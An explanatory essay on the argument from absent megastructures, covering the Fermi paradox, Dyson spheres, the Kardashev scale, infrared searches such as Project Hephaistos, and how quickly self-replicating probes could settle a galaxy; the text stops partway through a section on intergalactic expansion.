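# Would advanced civilisations colonise their surroundings? The argument from absent megastructures

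## The argument from absence and the terms it uses

Astronomers have found no sign that any civilisation has spread beyond its home world. Nobody from another star lives on Earth, and no search has confirmed a megastructure, meaning an artificial structure, or swarm of structures, on the scale of a planet or a star. According to *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026), surveys have so far found no confirmed technosignature (an observable trace of technology beyond Earth) of a civilisation using the whole energy output of its star.

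The argument from absence treats this emptiness as evidence about how common advanced civilisations are. The Galaxy has about 10¹¹ stars and is about ten billion years old, so other civilisations have had many places to arise and could have done so long before ours. If many had arisen, the reasoning goes, at least one would have expanded and would by now be here or be visible from here. Since we see nothing, such civilisations must be absent or very rare. Opponents reply that a civilisation may choose to stay at home, run into limits as it spreads, or spread without building anything a telescope could detect. The strength of these replies depends partly on whether the argument is based on the absence of aliens on Earth or the absence of visible engineering around other stars.

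### Fermi's question and Hart's argument

The puzzle's usual name, the Fermi paradox, goes back to a lunch at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950. The physicist Enrico Fermi, eating with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, suddenly asked "Where is everybody?", and the others laughed because they all understood he meant extraterrestrials. Fermi never published on the subject. The only record of the conversation is the letters that Jones collected from the three surviving guests more than thirty years later for *Where Is Everybody?* (1985), and their memories differ. Teller thought little came of the question, except perhaps a remark that we live "somewhere in the sticks" of the Galaxy. York remembered Fermi making estimates for Earth-like planets, life on them and the lifetime of high technology, and concluding that we "ought to have been visited long ago and many times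 over".

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), the astronomer Michael Hart started from an observation he called Fact A: "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." Fact A rules out visitors who stayed, but not visitors who came and left. Hart thought scientists had disregarded it because nobody had obtained it by measurement, and he wanted it explained like any other fact. He argued that intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy would eventually have achieved space travel and colonised the Galaxy, as people colonised the Earth, but "they are not here; therefore they do not exist". He added that an extensive search for radio messages was probably a waste of time and money. In 1980 Frank Tipler extended the argument to self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on, and concluded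 that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe.

Robert Gray objected to both halves of the familiar name. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, found no use of the phrase in print before 1977, which is twenty-seven years after the lunch but only two after Hart's paper, and that first use credits Hart with the simplest answer. Gray preferred "Hart-Tipler argument". He read Fermi as doubting that interstellar travel was feasible, and not as doubting that extraterrestrials exist. As for "paradox", Gray pointed out that Hart's reasoning is a *reductio ad absurdum*: assume that they exist, derive that they would be here, observe that they are not. Such an argument refutes its assumption only if every other step is true, and Gray listed four steps that it takes for granted:

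- interstellar travel is feasible;
- the Galaxy would fill quickly;
- Earth would be among the settled worlds;
- the settled state would last for many millions or billions of years.

*There Is No Fermi Paradox* (Freitas, 1985) calls the inference from absence formally invalid. Senator William Proxmire had cited Tipler's version of it in 1981, when he cut off the next year's funding for NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

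Gray's account of the publishing history is sound, but his reading of Fermi is less well supported. It relies on York's recollection that Fermi went on to suggest that interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or that civilisations might not last long enough to attempt it. But York told Jones that he was "much hazier" about these last remarks and that Jones should probably discount them. Gray quotes the remarks without that warning. He also omits York's preceding sentence, about visits that ought to have happened, which is close to Hart's premise.

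In *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2016) called the question of attribution irrelevant, because renaming the problem would leave it exactly as hard. He argued that the question of visits to Earth is only a special case of what the writer and scientist David Brin had called the Great Silence, the lack of any detectable activity or trace of other civilisations. Ćirković is right about the name, and his broader formulation also avoids some of Gray's four assumptions, because a civilisation need not travel to be detectable. But it adds assumptions about what civilisations build and what our instruments can detect, so Gray's logical objection applies to these new assumptions.

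### Travelling, settling, using energy and being visible

"Expansion" can mean at least four things, and a civilisation could manage one without the next.

Travelling to another star is the least demanding step. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I*, observe that humans have in a minimal sense begun, since the Voyager and Pioneer probes are leaving the Solar System, although they will stop working long before they cover the distance to the nearest stars. Settling is much more demanding, because something has to arrive that can survive, grow and eventually send out ships of its own.

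Using all of a star's energy is also a separate achievement. The Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, more than ten trillion times the roughly 10¹³ watts that humanity generates, and Wright and colleagues judge starships a far simpler technology than anything that could capture that much power. Finally, whether a civilisation is visible depends on the observer as well as the civilisation. A galaxy with colonies on a billion planets would look empty from Earth if those colonies used little energy. Infrared telescopes might, however, find a civilisation from a great distance if it had completely enclosed its own star, even if it had never left that star.

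### Dyson's proposal and the Kardashev scale

The idea of enclosing a star entered astronomy as part of a proposal for finding other civilisations. In 1960 astronomers were starting to listen for radio signals, which works only if somebody transmits. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1960) proposed also looking for the infrared radiation that a large civilisation would give off whether or not it wanted attention.

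Dyson's reasoning was Malthusian. Industry that grows by 1 per cent a year grows about a trillionfold in 3,000 years, a very short time compared with the life of a star, so any civilisation we observe has probably had time to reach the limits of its matter and energy. In a system like ours, those limits are the mass of Jupiter and the output of the Sun. Dyson calculated that taking Jupiter apart would require as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, the material would form a layer two or three metres thick, enough in his view to live on and to house the machinery for collecting sunlight. A distant observer would detect a dark object instead of the star, just as luminous but radiating in the infrared.

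Such an arrangement is now called a Dyson sphere, a name that misleads people into imagining a solid shell. Dyson soon explained that he meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, explains why a rigid shell would fail. The star's gravity exerts no net force on a uniform sphere around it, so nothing would keep the shell centred and it could drift into the star. A shell ten metres thick would also buckle unless its material were about a billion times stiffer than the stiffest known. A swarm has neither problem, and it can also be partial. Its covering fraction is the share of the star's light that it intercepts. Dyson called the idea "a little joke" in a 2008 interview, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

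In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by power use, while working out how strong a radio transmitter each could run. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016) reproduces his figures. Type I was humanity as it then stood, at about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II could harness the output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III commanded energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Most writers now use Type I for a civilisation with a planet's worth of power. Some mean by this all the starlight that falls on the planet, a definition that Gray could trace back only to 1994, according to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026). A common formula fills in the gaps:

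K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts, so K is 1 at 10¹⁶ watts, 2 at 10²⁶ and 3 at 10³⁶. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) places humanity between 0.55 and 0.76, depending on the exact definition. The Kardashev scale measures only power, so a Type II civilisation might occupy one star system or draw the same total from a thousand.

### Waste heat, and how warm a full sphere would be

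A civilisation cannot make energy disappear by using it. Work done by a computer or a factory ends as heat, and the heat has to go somewhere or the machinery cooks. Storage offers no way out over long periods: Wright calculates that in under a thousand years the Sun emits enough energy to tear Jupiter apart atom by atom and throw the pieces out of the Solar System. He writes the budget as

α + ε = γ + ν

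with every term a fraction of the star's output. On the left are the starlight collected (α) and any energy generated by other means (ε). On the right are the waste heat (γ) and whatever leaves in a more orderly form, such as laser beams (ν). If ε and ν are small, γ equals α. A swarm that intercepts a tenth of its star's light then dims the star by a tenth and returns that tenth as infrared.

The temperature of a complete sphere follows from the same bookkeeping. A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. In a steady state a sphere of radius R must radiate everything it receives from a star of luminosity L:

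L = 4πR²σT⁴

The Sun's luminosity is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts (usually rounded to 4 × 10²⁶). A sphere at the Earth's orbital radius, 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, has an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres, so each square metre has to radiate about 1,360 watts. This gives a temperature of roughly 390 K, or about 120 °C, with the emission peaking near 7 microns, in the mid-infrared. Dyson's sphere, at twice that radius, has four times the area and a temperature of about 277 K, so its emission peaks close to the 10 microns he recommended searching.

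Some sources, including a 2014 paper by Wright and colleagues, give a lower temperature of 255 K for a sphere the size of the Earth's orbit. This is too low to balance the Sun's output. At 255 K the sphere would radiate only about 240 watts per square metre, or about 18 per cent of the Sun's power in total, so it would heat up until it reached 390 K, the value in Wright's later review. The 255 K figure applies to the Earth, which intercepts sunlight over a disc with a quarter of its surface area and reflects some of it. A full sphere would need a radius about 2.4 times that of the Earth's orbit to stay at 255 K. The difference matters little for a search, since both temperatures put the glow in the mid-infrared.

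Better engineering does not remove the heat. A 390 K sphere around the Sun could in principle turn 93 per cent of the sunlight into useful work, but if that work is computation, all of it becomes heat too. A civilisation could emit less heat by exporting its energy. Wright finds that a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun that beamed away as much energy as physics permits would cool to 160 K and emit only about 3 per cent of the Sun's output as heat.

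### The argument in numbered premises

With these terms in place, the argument can be set out as follows.

1. Technological civilisations arise elsewhere, many of them before ours.
2. Some of them become able to expand, either to other stars or to most of the energy of their own.
3. At least one of those does expand.
4. Its expansion would by now have reached us or be visible to us.
5. We observe neither.
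6. So such civilisations are absent or very rare.

Premise 5 contradicts the first four taken together, and logic alone does not settle which of them to give up. The conclusion follows only for someone who trusts premises 2, 3 and 4 more than premise 1. The conclusion also applies only to civilisations that would expand. If the galaxy is full of civilisations that are content to stay at home, premise 3 is false and premise 1 is unaffected.

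The "by now" in premise 4 rests on a comparison of ages. *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, 2009) cites calculations by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver that put the median age of Earth-like planets in the Galaxy at about 6.4 billion years, nearly two billion more than the Earth's. The usual estimates for settling the whole Galaxy are a hundred million years or less. If civilisations take about as long to develop as ours did, a typical civilisation elsewhere should therefore have had more than enough time to settle it.

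Ćirković also distinguishes the absence of visitors in the Solar System from the absence of anything detectable at all. The second kind covers two cases, because searchers can look for one enclosed star or for a galaxy full of them. Arguments from these three absences rest on different assumptions.

| Assumption | Nobody has settled Earth (Fact A) | No nearby star is enclosed | No galaxy is full of enclosed stars |
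|---|---|---|---|
| Travel between stars is feasible | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Settlements keep founding new ones | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| They would include the Solar System, and last | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Energy use grows to a large share of starlight | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| The waste heat is warm enough for our telescopes | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

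Fact A is a much firmer observation, because we can tell without a telescope that the Earth is not a colony, although small probes elsewhere in the Solar System would be easier to miss. But it concerns only one place, which settlers might have had reasons to leave alone. An absence of megastructures covers many more places, and Wright and colleagues stress that each galaxy is in effect an independent run of Hart's thought experiment. However, this evidence is only as good as the searches behind it, and we can infer little from it about civilisations that build on a smaller scale.

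Hart sorted the rival explanations of Fact A into four classes, which he meant to cover every plausible alternative to his own:

- Physical explanations hold that some physical, astronomical, biological or engineering difficulty makes space travel infeasible, which denies premise 2.
- Sociological explanations hold that extraterrestrials have chosen not to come, through lack of interest, motivation or organisation or for political reasons, which denies premise 3; Hart also put self-destruction by nuclear war here.
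- Temporal explanations hold that advanced civilisations arose too recently to have reached us, which denies premise 4.
- Explanations of the "they have come" kind hold that visitors did reach the Earth, although we do not observe them here at present.

Hart rejected all four classes of explanation. He rejected the sociological class chiefly because any such explanation would have to hold for every civilisation at every time. He designed the classes to explain the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth, so the last one needs restating when applied to distant stars. Wright and colleagues widen it to "They Exist and We Have Not Noticed Them", which includes civilisations that have spread across the Galaxy but use too little energy, or shed their heat at too low a temperature, for present surveys to detect.

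## What searches for megastructures have found

Astronomers have looked for Dyson spheres since the 1980s without confirming one. They would probably have detected a thick, warm swarm around a nearby star, but a star with a thin or cold swarm could have looked ordinary in every search so far.

### How a search works

Searchers begin by predicting the spectrum of a star with covering fraction α and collectors at temperature T. Curtis, Wright and colleagues, in the newest paper of the Ĝ series (August 2026), write the result as

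L(ν) = (1 − α) L₀(ν) + α L₀ × πB(ν, T) / σT⁴

Here L₀(ν) is the star's normal output at frequency ν, L₀ is its total output, and B is the Planck function, which describes the glow of an ideal warm body. The first term is the starlight that escapes and the second is the waste heat.

The second term is much easier to detect. A swarm at 300 K that covers 1 per cent of a Sun-like star dims its visible light by 1 per cent, which is too little to stand out from the uncertainty about how bright the star should be. At 12 microns, where the star emits very little, the same swarm makes the system about seven times as bright. But the added brightness depends strongly on the swarm's temperature. At 22 microns, a 1 per cent swarm at 50 K would brighten the system by less than half, and one at 30 K by less than a thousandth.

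The optical measurements now come mostly from Gaia, a European satellite that also measures the distances of stars. The infrared ones come from 2MASS, a ground-based survey, and from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the sky at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 microns. Astronomers use the shorter wavelengths to work out a star's type and how bright it should be at the longer wavelengths, then pick out the stars that are much brighter than expected.

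Nearly all of these have a natural excess, usually from dust, which also absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared. Young stars still have the dusty discs they formed in. Gas falling from the disc onto the star emits a red hydrogen line called Hα, so a strong Hα line is a reason to drop a candidate. Older stars can have debris discs, made of dust from collisions between small bodies or planets. Most are faint, but rare "extreme" debris discs re-emit more than 1 per cent of the star's light. Amiri (2026), in *Dyson spheres on H–R diagram*, proposes using spectra to distinguish dust from a swarm, since silicate dust often produces a bump near 10 microns and a swarm should have a smooth spectrum.

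Background galaxies are harder to remove. WISE blurs together everything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 microns and 12 arcseconds at 22 microns (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). If a dusty galaxy lies behind a star, the two appear as one source with the star's visible light and the galaxy's infrared.

### Early searches

The satellite IRAS collected the first all-sky infrared data in the 1980s. Slysh calculated in 1985 that it could detect nearly complete spheres out to about 3,000 light years. But Wright and colleagues recount that unexpected clouds of cool dust across the sky, called "infrared cirrus", made IRAS much less sensitive to them than astronomers had hoped.

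Jugaku and Nishimura compared the brightness of 365 Sun-like stars within about 80 light years at 2.2 and 12 microns and found no likely full or partial sphere. They later added 180 more stars with the same result. Carrigan instead compared the spectra of about 11,000 IRAS sources with those expected from spheres at 100 to 600 K, and very few were even weak candidates. Most of those showed a silicon carbide feature typical of carbon stars. The best candidate, IRAS 20369+5131, closely matched a body at 376 K, but it is more likely a distant red giant without that feature. A smooth spectrum, the test Amiri recommends, therefore does not prove that a source is a sphere.

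In 1999, Annis looked for galaxies that were missing light. The rotation speed of a spiral galaxy predicts its brightness, and enclosing its stars would dim the galaxy without slowing its rotation. A similar relation holds for elliptical galaxies. Annis searched 57 spirals and 106 ellipticals and found none that were at least 1.5 magnitudes too faint, a loss of about 75 per cent of their light. The method works whatever the temperature of the swarms. But natural scatter in these relations hides losses of up to about 50 per cent, and Annis took the galaxies from optical catalogues, which would not have listed a completely enclosed one.

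### Whole galaxies in the WISE data

WISE made much larger searches possible. In 2014, Wright and colleagues reported from a first look at its data that very few galaxies, if any, emit more than 40 per cent of their starlight as waste heat.

Griffith, Wright and colleagues followed this in 2015 with a survey of about 100,000 galaxies that appear large enough for WISE to resolve. They removed galaxies with ordinary colours and kept those whose infrared emission could amount to at least 25 per cent of the starlight. To set an upper limit, they assumed each galaxy contains only old stars and waste heat. This is deliberately generous because it treats all the glow of natural dust as possibly artificial.

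Under this assumption, no galaxy in the sample had more than 5.7 times as much waste heat as escaping starlight. If the heat is recycled starlight, this ratio equals α / (1 − α), where α is the covering fraction, so α is at most 85 per cent. If a civilisation produced the heat without covering its stars, it could be using up to 5.7 times as much energy as its galaxy emits in starlight. If the fifty galaxies that kept these limits high all turn out to be natural, the maximum ratio falls to 1, which corresponds to a covering fraction of 50 per cent. Even then, a civilisation that used a third of its galaxy's starlight could have been in the sample without standing out.

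Colour alone is a poor way to identify swarms of megastructures in other galaxies. Curtis, Wright and colleagues added simulated swarms to measurements of real galaxies. Even with half their light blocked, these galaxies had colours like those of galaxies that are full of dust or have an active galactic nucleus, a central black hole that is swallowing matter.

Two groups tried to get below this limit in 2026. In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026), Huang and colleagues treated all the infrared light from about 20,000 nearby galaxies, plus a margin for error, as possible waste heat. They quote covering fractions below 1.7 to 2.9 per cent for temperatures of 150 to 600 K. Curtis, Wright and colleagues object that these percentages compare a typical cap on heat with the starlight of the Milky Way rather than that of each galaxy. This problem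 affects the percentages more than the caps themselves. Counting all the infrared light as waste heat can only make a cap too loose. Huang and colleagues also left out every galaxy with the colours of a starburst (a burst of star formation) or an active nucleus, which could have removed a real civilisation.

Curtis, Wright and colleagues modelled 129 nearby galaxies separately, using measurements in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. Each model included stars, dust, a central black hole and a possible swarm. The visible and ultraviolet light shows how much dust a galaxy should contain, and so how much infrared light the dust should emit. They tested the method in 1,419 trials by adding artificial swarms at 300 K with covering fractions from 0 to 50 per cent. In elliptical galaxies, which have little dust, they detected about half of the swarms with covering fractions of 4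 to 5 per cent. In spirals, the same detection rate required a covering fraction of about 20 per cent.

None of the 129 real galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light. The resulting limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms covering a quarter of their light. This is close to the 2.3 per cent given by the usual rule for zero detections, 3/N, which assumes that every swarm would be detected. The limits for individual galaxies are much tighter, typically below 0.3 per cent for quiet ones without a dominant active nucleus. The 4 to 5 per cent figure is a safer guide to what the search could have identified, because a smaller swarm in a real galaxy is easy to mistake for dust. M77 remains ambiguous even at high covering fractions, because its dusty nucleus looks so much like a warm swarm that either could explain the total light.

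All their limits apply only above 100 K. Below about 25 K, a swarm would emit outside every band they used, and a galaxy with many cold spheres would look like one with fewer stars. In 2016, Lacki had searched for the coldest case, a completely enclosed galaxy radiating just above the temperature of the cosmic microwave background (about 3 K). The Planck satellite's catalogue contained no such source, a null result that covers roughly three million galaxies. Lacki concluded that Type III civilisations effectively do not exist in the observable universe. That conclusion is too strong, because the search could not have found a partly enclosed galaxy or a warm one.

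### Project Hephaistos

The largest completed search for spheres around individual stars is Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University. In the first paper, *Project Hephaistos I* (2022), Suazo and colleagues used Gaia and WISE data to limit how common partial spheres can be out to about 16,000 light years. In the fourth, *Project Hephaistos* (2026), Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues call these limits relatively weak, except for spheres that cover a very high fraction of their star, because natural dust, notably around young stars, produces the same excess infrared light.

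The second paper, *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), searched for individual candidates among about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. It fitted models of a star with a partial sphere and discarded stars with signs of youth, variable brightness or obvious neighbours. The seven that remained, labelled A to G, are all M dwarfs, the small, cool type that makes up most of the Galaxy's stars. Their excess infrared light at 12 and 22 microns would fit spheres at 100 to 275 K that cover 7 to 17 per cent of the star.

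Dust, the obvious alternative, fitted the observations badly. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the seven stars, and three similar ones (H, I and J) whose infrared signals had been too faint for the original list, are ordinary mature M dwarfs. They took spectra of five. Four showed no Hα emission, and the fifth showed only a weak line that normal stellar activity would produce, so discs left over from the stars' formation are unlikely. Extreme debris discs were still possible, but they would have had to be a new kind, because the only ones known around M dwarfs show Hα emission, according to Zackrisson and colleagues.

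Background galaxies explain the excess better. The most likely kind is the hot dust-obscured galaxy, in which dust around a feeding black hole glows brightly at 12 and 22 microns and blocks nearly all light at shorter wavelengths. M dwarfs seldom emit detectable, steady radio waves, so a radio source close to one suggests a galaxy behind it. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) report in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* that they had earlier found such sources near A, B and G. Sharper radio images showed that the one near G is an active galactic nucleus more than 5 arcseconds from the star, and most of the 12- and 22-micron light comes from it.

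They compared the Gaia position of each of the other nine stars with the centre of the infrared light. B's light is centred on the star at 3.4 microns, but at 12 microns the centre is 2.7 arcseconds away, within half an arcsecond of the radio source. C's 12-micron light is centred 3.8 arcseconds from the star and only 0.4 arcseconds from a faint object that an infrared catalogue lists as 90 per cent likely to be a galaxy.

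The shifts alone would prove little, because Ren and colleagues measured ordinary M dwarfs in the same way and found that offsets of 2 to 3 arcseconds at 12 microns are common. B and C are convincing because, in each case, the infrared light coincides with a separate object that other telescopes had detected.

D and E had neither a radio source nor a significant shift, and Ren and colleagues rated the evidence against them as weak. The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) observed both in 2025. A sphere or disc with the temperatures that Suazo and colleagues inferred would lie within about one Earth-Sun distance of its star. It would appear less than 0.01 arcseconds across, so JWST would show it and the star as a single point. Zackrisson and colleagues instead found a separate galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. The star supplies about 80 per cent of the light at 5.6 microns in both cases,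 but at 15 microns it supplies only about 2 per cent for D and 10 per cent for E.

The spectra confirm that the infrared sources are far beyond the Milky Way. The galaxy behind D has a redshift of 0.92 and resembles a hot dust-obscured galaxy. The galaxy behind E has a redshift of 0.41 and looks like a dusty starburst. Where the researchers could measure the stars separately, they found no infrared excess. The evidence is less direct for E, because a bright clump of the galaxy overlaps the star at the longer wavelengths. However, the spectrum taken at the star's position shows the galaxy's features.

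In 2024, Suazo and colleagues considered background galaxies and expected them to explain only a minority of the candidates. They estimated that a star has a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a suitable galaxy. They applied this chance to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 microns, which gives two or three cases. Zackrisson and colleagues found that this step was weak, because WISE may have detected some of those stars at both wavelengths only with the added light of a galaxy. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. This is an overestimate, because some of the galaxies would also be visible in optical images and the selection would have rejected those stars.

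A better estimate depends on how many faint, very red galaxies there are. Hot dust-obscured galaxies within 3.25 arcseconds could explain all seven candidates only if there were at least 0.5 such galaxies per square degree. Surveys have found about 0.03 brighter ones per square degree. Most of the candidates are roughly one magnitude fainter, and Zackrisson and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect ten times as many galaxies at that brightness, or about 0.3 per square degree. That is close to the required number, and candidate E shows that other dusty galaxies contribute too.

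| Candidate | Distance (light years) | Sphere that would fit | Status of the infrared excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 138 K, 8% | Radio source about 1.3 arcseconds away; a galaxy is likely but unconfirmed |
| B | 690 | 275 K, 7% | Strong evidence for a galaxy |
| C | 720 | 187 K, 14% | Strong evidence for a galaxy |
| D | 690 | 178 K, 16% | Galaxy, shown by JWST |
| E | 900 | 180 K, 8% | Galaxy, shown by JWST |
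| F | 860 | 176 K, 17% | Unexplained; no contaminant found |
| G | 820 | 100 K, 13% | Active galactic nucleus, shown by radio images |
| H | 880 | 130 K, 10% | Ambiguous; possible galaxy nearby |
| I | 550 | 99 K, 15% | Unexplained; no contaminant found |
| J | 940 | 114 K, 6% | Ambiguous; two possible contaminants nearby |

Of the original seven candidates, only F has no evidence against it. D and E also had none until JWST observed them, so this is a poor reason to suspect that F is a Dyson sphere. F's lack of radio emission does not rule out a hot dust-obscured galaxy, because Ren and colleagues found radio counterparts for only 12 of 144 known galaxies of this type. The JWST programme includes A but not F or I.

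### A new candidate from September 2026

Torlakcik (2026), in *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star*, reports another M dwarf, found in a search of 20.8 million stars and about 410 light years away. It is 4.65 times as bright at 12 microns as expected. The excess amounts to 2.2 per cent of the star's output and corresponds to a temperature of roughly 300 to 350 K. It appears in all 16 available WISE exposures, which span about 30 hours.

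The infrared light is centred within a tenth of an arcsecond of the star, so a hidden galaxy would have to lie almost exactly behind it. A known neighbour 6 arcseconds away cannot account for the light. Such a close alignment is much rarer than the ones behind D and E, but a search of 20.8 million stars could still include one. Torlakcik tested 5,125 combinations of galaxy type, redshift and dust. About three quarters would have been too bright at some other wavelength, but the rest remain possible. Warm dust also remains possible, although it would have to form an extreme disc around a star that shows no sign of youth. Torlakcik does not argue for an artificial origin, and sharper infrared images would be the next test.

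### What the searches exclude

The 2024 search covered five million stars, about one in 20,000 of those in the Galaxy. It did not produce a formal limit, because it could have rejected a real sphere as dusty or variable.

Searches are far from able to detect small installations. Collectors with the cross-section of the Earth, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, would intercept about five parts in ten billion of the sunlight. The excess that Torlakcik found is tens of millions of times larger. Cold spheres are also easy to miss, especially around faint stars. Amiri calculates that a sphere around a 5,000 K white dwarf, with a radius of half the Earth's distance from the Sun, would have a temperature of only 53 K.

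For galaxies, the covering fraction is a share of the light, not of the stars. Most of a galaxy's light comes from its brightest stars, so a civilisation could enclose many red dwarfs and still have a covering fraction below 5 per cent.

| Search | Sample and distance | Covering fraction excluded | Temperature | Not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jugaku and Nishimura | 545 Sun-like stars within 80 light years | Substantial partial to full spheres | Warm enough to glow at 12 microns | Thin or cold swarms |
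| Hephaistos, 2022 | Stars out to 16,000 light years | Useful limits only for very high fractions | Warm enough for WISE | Most partial spheres |
| Hephaistos, 2024 | 5 million stars within 1,000 light years | No formal limit; no confirmed sphere | Candidates at 100–275 K | Swarms of a few per cent or less; spheres rejected as dusty stars |
| Annis | 163 galaxies | About 75% or more | Any | Smaller fractions; galaxies too dim for optical catalogues |
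| Griffith, Wright and colleagues | About 100,000 galaxies | Above 85%, or 50% if the fifty unexplained galaxies are natural | Warm enough for WISE | Use of a third of the starlight |
| Huang and colleagues | About 20,000 nearby galaxies | Above 1.7–2.9% of the Milky Way's starlight | 150–600 K | Civilisations in the dusty or active galaxies left out |
| Curtis, Wright and colleagues | 129 nearby galaxies | Above about 5% in quiet galaxies, 20% in spirals | Above 100 K | Cold swarms; smaller fractions; swarms that resemble an active nucleus |
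| Lacki | About 3 million galaxies, those like the Milky Way out to 2.3 billion light years | Complete enclosure only | Just above 3 K | Partial or warmer enclosure |

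## How quickly a galaxy could be settled, and where settlement might stall

The absence of any visible sign of other civilisations is evidence against their existence only if an expanding one would have had time to reach us. Most estimates of the time needed to cross the Galaxy fall between a million and a billion years, and the Galaxy is about ten billion years old. It is harder to say whether settlement would continue once it had begun, and whether it would leave gaps large enough to contain the Earth.

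### Hart's ship

Hart considered a ship that cruises at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c) and would reach Sirius in 88 years. At that speed a ship of mass M has a kinetic energy of about 0.005Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007Fc², and Hart assumed that the engine could turn a third of this into motion of the ship:

0.005 Mc² = 0.007 Fc² / 3

This gives F = 2.14M, so the ship and its fuel together weigh 3.14M. The ship must also carry its braking fuel from the start, which multiplies the total by 3.14 again, giving a launch mass of 9.88M. The ship therefore sets out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. At 0.09c the figure falls to 6.5 times.

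Hart lumped all of a rocket's losses into that one third, but the standard rocket equation gives nearly the same answer. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) assumes a fusion engine, of a kind nobody has built, with an effective exhaust speed of 0.084c. With that engine, the launch mass comes to about 11M.

The total energy needed depends on the ship's mass, M, which is enormous if the ship has to carry a society. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2020) cites Stephen Ashworth's estimate that a ship of ten million tonnes carrying 10,000 people at 0.05c would need 6.9 × 10²⁴ joules. Humanity, at its present 10¹³ watts, would take about 20,000 years to generate that much. Ashworth's imagined economy of 900 billion people spread through the Solar System would take six years, and the Sun emits that much in about a fiftieth of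 a second. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues think the energy required might deter every civilisation. It would stop us, but it would be a tiny share of the energy available to a civilisation with even a thin Dyson sphere.

Hart then imagined expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years. The resulting colonies would later send out expeditions of their own. Without pauses between voyages, the settlement front (the moving boundary between settled and unsettled systems) would advance at a tenth of the speed of light and cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that time.

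Those pauses are short. A voyage of 20 light years takes 200 years, and a new colony might need longer than that before it could build starships. However, longer pauses do not make it plausible that settlers are still on their way. Hart's 650,000 years correspond to 3,250 hops of 20 light years. A pause of 5,000 years after each would raise the total to about 17 million years, which is still less than 0.2 per cent of the Galaxy's age. For the crossing to take ten billion years, every colony along the way would have to wait about three million years.

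### Probes that copy themselves

In Tipler's version of the argument, the home civilisation has to build only the first few self-replicating probes, because asteroids and moons along the way supply the material for the rest. Robert Freitas designed such a probe in 1980. Its working payload weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathered fuel slowly. Turning one probe into a hundred billion, enough for every star in the Galaxy, takes 37 doublings, which at 500 years each add up to less than 20,000 years. Nearly all the rest of the time needed to fill the Galaxy is travel. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for the whole process.

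Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because a copying error could produce a strain that multiplied without limit and turned the matter of the Galaxy into probes. Tipler had already suggested building in checks that would make any faulty copy fail as soon as it was made. Wiley compares the risk with cancer. Filling the Galaxy takes about 10¹¹ copies, far fewer than the roughly 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a human lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. But this comparison assumes that copying a probe is as reliable as copying a cell. A body also has defences that kill many faulty cells, while a faulty probe might be light years from the nearest healthy one. Even so, Sagan and Newman's objection depends on every civilisation being prudent, so a single reckless one would be enough to defeat it.

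Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand objected in 2005 that mutant probes would begin to prey on the others and so choke off the expansion. Wiley replies that healthy probes move outwards at full speed in every direction, so predators that arise on one side of the home star can never catch the probes on the other side. The predators could leave a "shadow" of unvisited stars behind them, and predators from enough separate mutations could surround the home star completely. Even then, the regions reached by several civilisations might together cover the Galaxy. Wright and colleagues argue that killer machines that adapt well enough to overrun a galaxy would themselves be a galaxy-spanning civilisation, whose absence would also need explaining.

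### From one galaxy to the next

Armstrong and Sandberg extended the calculation to other galaxies. They assume a payload of only 30 grams, including its artificial intelligence and manipulator arms, partly on the grounds that a one-gram acorn can build an oak. The power to launch the probes comes from a Dyson sphere built from Mercury. They calculate that automated factories could take the planet apart in 31 years, since each new collector provides power for more mining. Electromagnetic guns or lasers accelerate the probes, so each probe carries only the fuel it needs to stop.

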